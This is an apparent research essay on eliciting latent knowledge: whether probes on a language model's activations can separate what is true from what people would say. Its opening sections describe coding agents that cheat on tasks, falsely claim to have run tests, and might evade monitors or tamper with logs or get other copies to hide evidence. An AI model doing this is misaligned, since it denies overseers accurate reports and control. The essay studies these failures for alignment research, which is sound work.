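None of these cases requires a model smarter than its overseer. The agent only needs to have read a file that the overseer hasn't. This gap exists even for the most demanding reference human, because nobody has the answer until someone opens the log. So the premise that current models know little that no human knows is false for a model's own recent actions. An ordinary program that deletes a file without a message creates the same kind of gap, so the gap is weak evidence of how capable a system is. Unlike that program, current models also have some ability to work out what a reader will accept.

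Often the evaluator is only missing some observations, and logging can supply them. METR's estimate fell from over 270 hours to 11.3 because METR detected the cheating and counted it as failure. An evaluator can catch a false claim to have run the tests by searching the agent's list of commands, which takes a few seconds. Every useful log that the labeler reads also shrinks the disagreement set.

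But people have time to read very few of the logs, so OpenAI uses a model to read them. If 2% of a million responses are deceptive, a monitor that catches 84% of them still misses 3,200. Logs also show what an agent did but not why. An agent may change a test to correct a mistake in the test or to hide a mistake in the program, and asking the agent for its reason helps only if it answers honestly.

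A model's written reasoning can reveal some of its reasons, as long as it reflects what the model is doing. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehavior reassuring because it shows that OpenAI would probably have noticed worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to evade the monitoring. The fall in flagged responses from o3 to GPT-5 could likewise mean that GPT-5 misbehaves less or that it is better at evading monitoring. Measurements that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026 count against evasion. A monitor could infer more from GPT-5's written reasoning than from o3's, and GPT-5 was about as bad as o3 at following instructions to control what it wrote in its reasoning.

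More logs, like more cameras in the SmartVault, are useful but open to tampering. An agent may get around them if it can write to the files that record its actions or tell another copy of itself to hide evidence.

The log that could close the gap is also useful to an experimenter, who can hide it from the labelers and keep it as ground truth. This makes coding agents the easiest case so far for testing a reporter on questions its labelers get wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, follows the rules on 900 and cheats on 100. Reviewers who see only the finished work correctly clear the 900 and catch 30 of the 100. The experimenter trains a reporter on those 930 correct verdicts and then asks it about the other 70 tasks. A direct translator would report cheating on all 70, while a human simulator would report none.

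None of the studies of honesty training amounts to this test, mainly because their labels don't come from reviewers who saw less than the model did. In Barak's word-count experiment, the model could fool the grader, but a language model judged the confessions. In the proposed test, the 30 tasks on which the reviewers caught the agent would deserve the closest attention. They teach the reporter to admit to cheating, but only cheating that the reviewers could see, so the reporter could learn to admit only what a reviewer can see.

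## Whether language models store what is true apart from what people would say

A reporter trained on human verdicts may learn to reveal only what the people giving the verdicts can see. An experimenter could try to avoid that risk by using a probe, a small classifier that would read the model's own view from its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. But a language model may also compute what people would say about the text, since that helps it predict human writing, and the probe could pick up that instead of the model's own view.

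If current models compute both what is true and what people would say, and keep the two apart, an experimenter can compare a reporter's answers with each, but if they compute only one, the reporter can read only that one.

### A search that uses no labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. The method takes a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one text must be true and the other false. It runs both texts through the model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe trained on the activations could just learn which word came last.

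The probe turns each text's adjusted activations into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. Write $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The consistency term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is near zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the total is 0.25.

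A probe that gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9, and so treats the claim that cats are mammals as false, also scores 0.05. The method therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues measured its accuracy using whichever assignment did better on the test questions, though they also describe a way to identify the true group without labels in principle.

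They compared the method with asking the model directly, after adjusting the model's threshold so that it gave each answer half the time. They also trained a probe on the correct labels as an upper bound. The table gives the average accuracy over ten datasets.

| Model | Asking the model | Contrast-consistent search | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
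| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average gain is four points, about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. This average excludes a sixth model because its training data included most of the test datasets. Most of the gain comes from T5, and without T5 the average would be just under two points. Still, it was surprising that a search without labels worked at all.

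Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed at about 83%. The other models mostly ignored the wrong answers. The UnifiedQA result could mean that the model still stored the right answers when its output was misled, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop instead, because starting with correct answers had a similar effect.

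"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" acknowledges that its method wasn't tested on a model that was actively lying. The method also needs the model to evaluate whether text is true as it reads, and the paper says it is unclear when models do this. The datasets are a further limit for ELK, because all ten ask for things people can answer easily, such as the sentiment of a movie review or the topic of an article. On such questions, a feature for what is true and a feature for what people would say give the same answers, so scoring against an answer key can't distinguish them.

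### What else satisfies the same conditions

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a probe can satisfy both terms without detecting knowledge. Let $h$ be any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, with value 1 or 0. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a consistency term of $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. Its confidence term is also zero, because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. A probe that detects the letter z therefore gets a perfect score.

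This proves only that such probes exist, not that training would find them or that a simple probe could express them. So Farquhar's group at Google DeepMind tested what training finds. They mainly used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and compared contrast-consistent search with two standard ways of finding the main pattern in unlabeled data. The first three rows of the table use movie reviews, and the last uses short texts to be classified by topic.

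| Addition to the prompt | What the probes tracked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | the review's sentiment |
| "Banana" or "Shed" at the end, at random | which of the two words it was, in many runs of contrast-consistent search and reliably with the other methods |
| A statement that Alice thinks the review is positive, or negative, at random | Alice's opinion |
| Examples in which Alice misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism | Alice's wrong answer in almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search, usually the correct topic with the other methods |

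In all these experiments, a probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about the right answer. The searches without labels found something more prominent instead. Canavan and colleagues later tested unsupervised methods and found a similar weakness when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that Chinchilla has a feature for Alice's beliefs. A probe could get the result in the third row by checking whether the word at the end of the text matches the word in the sentence about Alice. The fourth row is harder to explain that way, because Alice has not yet given an opinion on the text.

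Burns and Farquhar's group disagreed about how many features in a model behave like truth. Burns expected only a few, perhaps two to eight, so that a search could list them all and a simple test could pick out the model's own view. Farquhar's group expected many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth. If so, adding more consistency rules would exclude a feature such as the letter z but not one such as Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method, starting from the observation that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge.

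### The 50/50 test

Burns proposed identifying the model's own view with questions that no person can answer. On these questions, the feature for human opinion should be near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own view should be near 0 or 1.

Running contrast-consistent search only on questions that nobody can answer would steer it away from human opinion. A feature that tracks human opinion would give both texts about 0.5 on such questions, which the method penalizes by 0.25 per question, while it barely penalizes a confident feature. This wouldn't steer the search toward the model's view in particular, since by the DeepMind proof any other confident feature scores just as well.

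People can also be confident and wrong, as the commenter on Burns's post pointed out. Erdős could not prove the conjecture in problem 1 but expected it to be true, so a feature for what he would say should have a value close to 1. A forecasting crowd may likewise give an event a 10% chance without knowing whether it will happen. In such cases, the experimenter has to compare the human feature with what people actually say rather than with 0.5.

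She also needs two checks:

- **Easy questions in the same test.** The human feature should be confident on these. If it reads 0.5 on everything, the probe may just have stopped working on this kind of text.
- **Answers that arrive later.** A probe can be confident about noise. On 100 yes/no questions with balanced answers, a useless feature gets 50 right on average, with a standard error of 5, so a feature that gets 55 right is not much evidence of anything.

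No published study appears to have run this test. Burns wrote in 2022 that the work lacked good test questions for superhuman knowledge. That is less true now, because Epoch's list of conjectures and the forecasting tournaments supply questions whose answers arrive later. Access to model internals may be the bigger obstacle. The experiments in this section all used models of about 70 billion parameters or fewer, whose internals the researchers could inspect, but only OpenAI can inspect GPT-6 Astra, which disproved two of Erdős's conjectures.

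The blog posts from Wen's study would be a reasonable trial run if the experimenter shows every pair in both orders to remove any position preference. The annotators did little better than chance, so a feature for their opinion should stay fairly near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should often be close to 0 or 1. This would test whether the procedure can separate two features when there is good reason to think the model and its labelers disagree, though it wouldn't show superhuman knowledge.

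### Characters who believe something else

The closest evidence for two separate features comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that person's beliefs as true. They used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, and mainly studied Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. They matched these with statements on the same topics that are also false but that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, a difference in how the model represents the two sets reflects the character's beliefs.

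The researchers trained a truth probe on 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. They rescaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, then measured how far different ways of training the model moved the scores of false statements toward 1. They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged the model, and counted how often it defended the claim.

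| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in the character's voice | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training, from a written account of the person's worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| On bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful text makes a model broadly harmful. The false claims in this row differ from those in the other rows. The shift covers only claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the defense rate also covers other topics.

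A model can therefore play Darwin fluently while its truth probe's output barely changes. Sturgeon's group also trained a probe to distinguish statements a character would accept from those he would reject. This probe's direction in the activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

This supports the idea that a model can represent what somebody would say separately from what is true, but less strongly than the figure suggests. Two random directions in Llama's 8,192-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude, so we should expect nearly perpendicular directions unless two features are related. The design also makes a relation less likely, because truth doesn't vary between the two sets of statements that the character probe had to separate.

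The truth probe may also respond to something other than truth. After the lighter character training, falsehoods that the character would have believed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements from the same era. Training had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement, perhaps because they sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

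Training that produced emergent misalignment changed the truth probe's readings as well as the model's answers, which raises another problem for a reporter. If training on mistaken labels did the same, what the model stores as true would shift toward the labelers' mistakes, and a direct translator would faithfully report them.

The earlier paper *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that probes on two open models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could read both what a story's main character believes and what an all-knowing observer would believe. The models favored the observer's belief. This is a small version of the SmartVault problem, with the owner as the character who sees less, except that the story itself gave the model both sets of facts.

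In the studies of stories and historical characters, people today know the right answer, so the feature that looks like the model's own view could equally represent what an informed modern person would say. The results therefore show that models can separate a particular human's beliefs from the truth as other humans know it, but not that they separate their own view from everything humans would say.

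Tests on popular misconceptions have the same limitation. Farquhar and colleagues tested the unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with myths. The probes on Chinchilla were inaccurate with an ordinary prompt, but did better when the prompt asked for literal answers, with or without a fictional Professor Smith who avoids common myths. The prompt shouldn't affect a probe that detects what the model stores as true. Some people also know that the myths are false and have written so, and their writing is probably in a language model's training data. A feature that rejects a myth may therefore represent what someone like the professor would say, rather than what is true.

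### Answers that a model encodes but doesn't state

Other work compares a model's activations with its own output instead of with people's opinions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe ranks answers better than every score based on the output, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

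One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2, an open model from Google, usually answered "BMW". The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 |
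| Probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on its activations | 8 of 8 |

The experiment tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each model. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average in relative terms. If the output-based score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would put the probe at 70%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

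Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand wherever it was missing from the sampled answers, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

The comparison between probe and output isn't quite even, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labeled questions and the output scores involved no training. But the test facts were kept out of the probe's training, so it couldn't have learned the answers there. It must have used something in the activations or in the form of the answers.

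Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) suggest in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most such knowledge is less hidden than it looks. They gave models premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest were made invalid by one change of meaning. The smallest model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, but a probe could distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, even in arguments with structures absent from the probe's training data.

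The model assigns scores to YES and NO just before it answers. The YES score exceeded the NO score by much more for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it never fell below the NO score, so the model never answered NO. Fitting one new threshold for this difference on other arguments corrected most of the errors.

| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
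| Probe on activations (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Difference between the YES and NO scores (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 94.2% |

The probe outperforms the scores by about 0.08 for the small model and by less than 0.01 for the large one. The large model's main problem was that 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

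Villuri's group also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given point. On long paths, which the models couldn't follow without writing out the steps, the probe should find nothing, and its AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the scores. On short paths, the AUCs were 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the scores. So a probe doesn't create a verdict the model hasn't computed, but it can improve on the scores when the model has partly computed one.

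A shifted threshold can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compare answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But another of Villuri's results may apply to the gap. When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the answer text predicted which answers were correct on new data as well as probes did, or better. A probe can therefore seem to detect hidden knowledge when it is detecting features of the text. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers to Gekhman's questions would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for the text.

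Neither study measures what people would say. A person with an encyclopedia can answer the questions about spouses and record labels, and a person who knows logic can check the arguments. If an answer is in the activations but not in the output, a direct translator would report it, which would help an owner who can't look it up. But the presence of that answer isn't evidence that the model distinguishes its own view from the human one.

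### Removing the wording of the question

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tried to separate a model's judgment from how it has to express it. A model may have to answer "Yes", "True" or "A" to convey the same judgment, and it often makes mistakes when the question changes from "Is the proposed answer correct?" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" A probe trained on the original question also makes mistakes after this change.

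Suppose, for example, that a model's first activation is 1 if the proposed answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Its second activation is 1 if the model is about to output "Yes" and −1 if it is about to output "No". With the original question the two always match, so a probe may learn to add them, which gives 2 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones. With the negated question they always have opposite signs, so the sum is always 0 and doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

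The remedy is to find the second activation and ignore it. Jang and colleagues gave the model the same item under different instructions and took the difference between the two sets of activations. The item hasn't changed, so the difference should reflect only the instructions. Across many items, these differences concentrate in a few directions, usually about eight. If $w$ is the probe's direction and the columns of $E$ are the directions for expression, the isolated judgment is

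$$(I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

In words, they remove the part of the probe that lies along those directions. In the example, this leaves only the first activation, which works for both questions.

They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets that cover whether a proposed answer is correct, whether one statement follows from another, and whether a response is safe. The table shows AUCs for the negated question, which they left out of the data used to find the directions.

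| Judgment | Original probe | Isolated judgment | Probe trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The correctness figures cover four of the models. The original probe had reached 0.815 on the ordinary question, so isolation recovered nearly all the loss. The model's own answers to the negated question had an AUC of 0.665. Jang's group also found that pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the models' answers toward "correct" in every combination of model and dataset, while random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to use this signal, which a probe's accuracy alone wouldn't show.

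The method is only partly "label-free". The directions for expression come from unlabeled data, but the main probe $w$ learned from the datasets' correct answers. For safety, those answers are people's judgments, so a high score means that the probe predicts what people think is safe. Jang and colleagues also fitted a version to the model's own answers to the ordinary question. That version needs no answer key, but it recovers the model's ordinary answer, so if the model ordinarily answers as people would, the isolated judgment will too.

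Their design could test the distinction that matters for ELK. An experimenter could keep the statement fixed and pair "Is this statement true?" with "Would most people say this statement is true?" If the model has two features, one for each question, the differences between the paired prompts should be large on statements where it predicts people will be wrong, and small elsewhere. Where people and the model agree, the differences would reflect only the change in wording, so the experimenter could subtract them from the rest.

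There is some evidence for a single view in a model's answers, as opposed to its activations. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers to 16 prompts from one inferred number per case, and adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. But none of the prompts asked what other people would think, so a second number for human opinion would not have helped predict the answers.

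### One truth-like feature, two or neither

There is fairly good evidence that language models have something like a truth feature that simple probes can read, and that they can hold a particular character's beliefs separately from it. So they probably have more than one truth-like feature. Burns had in mind the model's own view and what informed people would say. The studies above use questions on which these two would agree, so present evidence doesn't show whether models store them as one feature or two.

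On questions that people can't answer or tend to get wrong, the test could come out in several ways.

| Feature for what people would say | Feature for the model's own view | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| matches people | confident and mostly right | the model keeps two features |
| not found | confident and mostly right | the model has one feature, which tracks its own view |
| matches people | not found | the model has only a picture of human opinion, or doesn't know the answers |
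| matches people | confident but right half the time | the search found an unrelated feature |

The null result would be finding no feature that is both confident and right. That would fit Burns's guess about the models of 2022, but the experimenter would first have to rule out several more mundane explanations. One is that the model doesn't know the answers. The experimenter can check this by looking at the scores for YES and NO, as Villuri's group did with the ant. If those scores beat chance, the model has the knowledge and the probe missed it.

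The model may also store its view in a form that a simple probe can't read. Experimenters could test for that by training a more flexible probe on half of the questions once their answers are known. If it succeeds on the other half, the feature exists and the search without labels missed it. A model may also be able to work out an answer without having a view beforehand, as was probably the case with Astra's disproofs. The experimenter should then read the activations at several points during the work, since a reading taken before it starts would find nothing.

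The number of questions also matters. With 100 questions, a feature that is truly right 60% of the time would score less than two standard errors above chance in about half of all experiments. Even a well-powered null result on an open model would be weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. A model that knows little that people don't would gain little from a separate feature for what is true, but a model with more knowledge of its own may have learned one.
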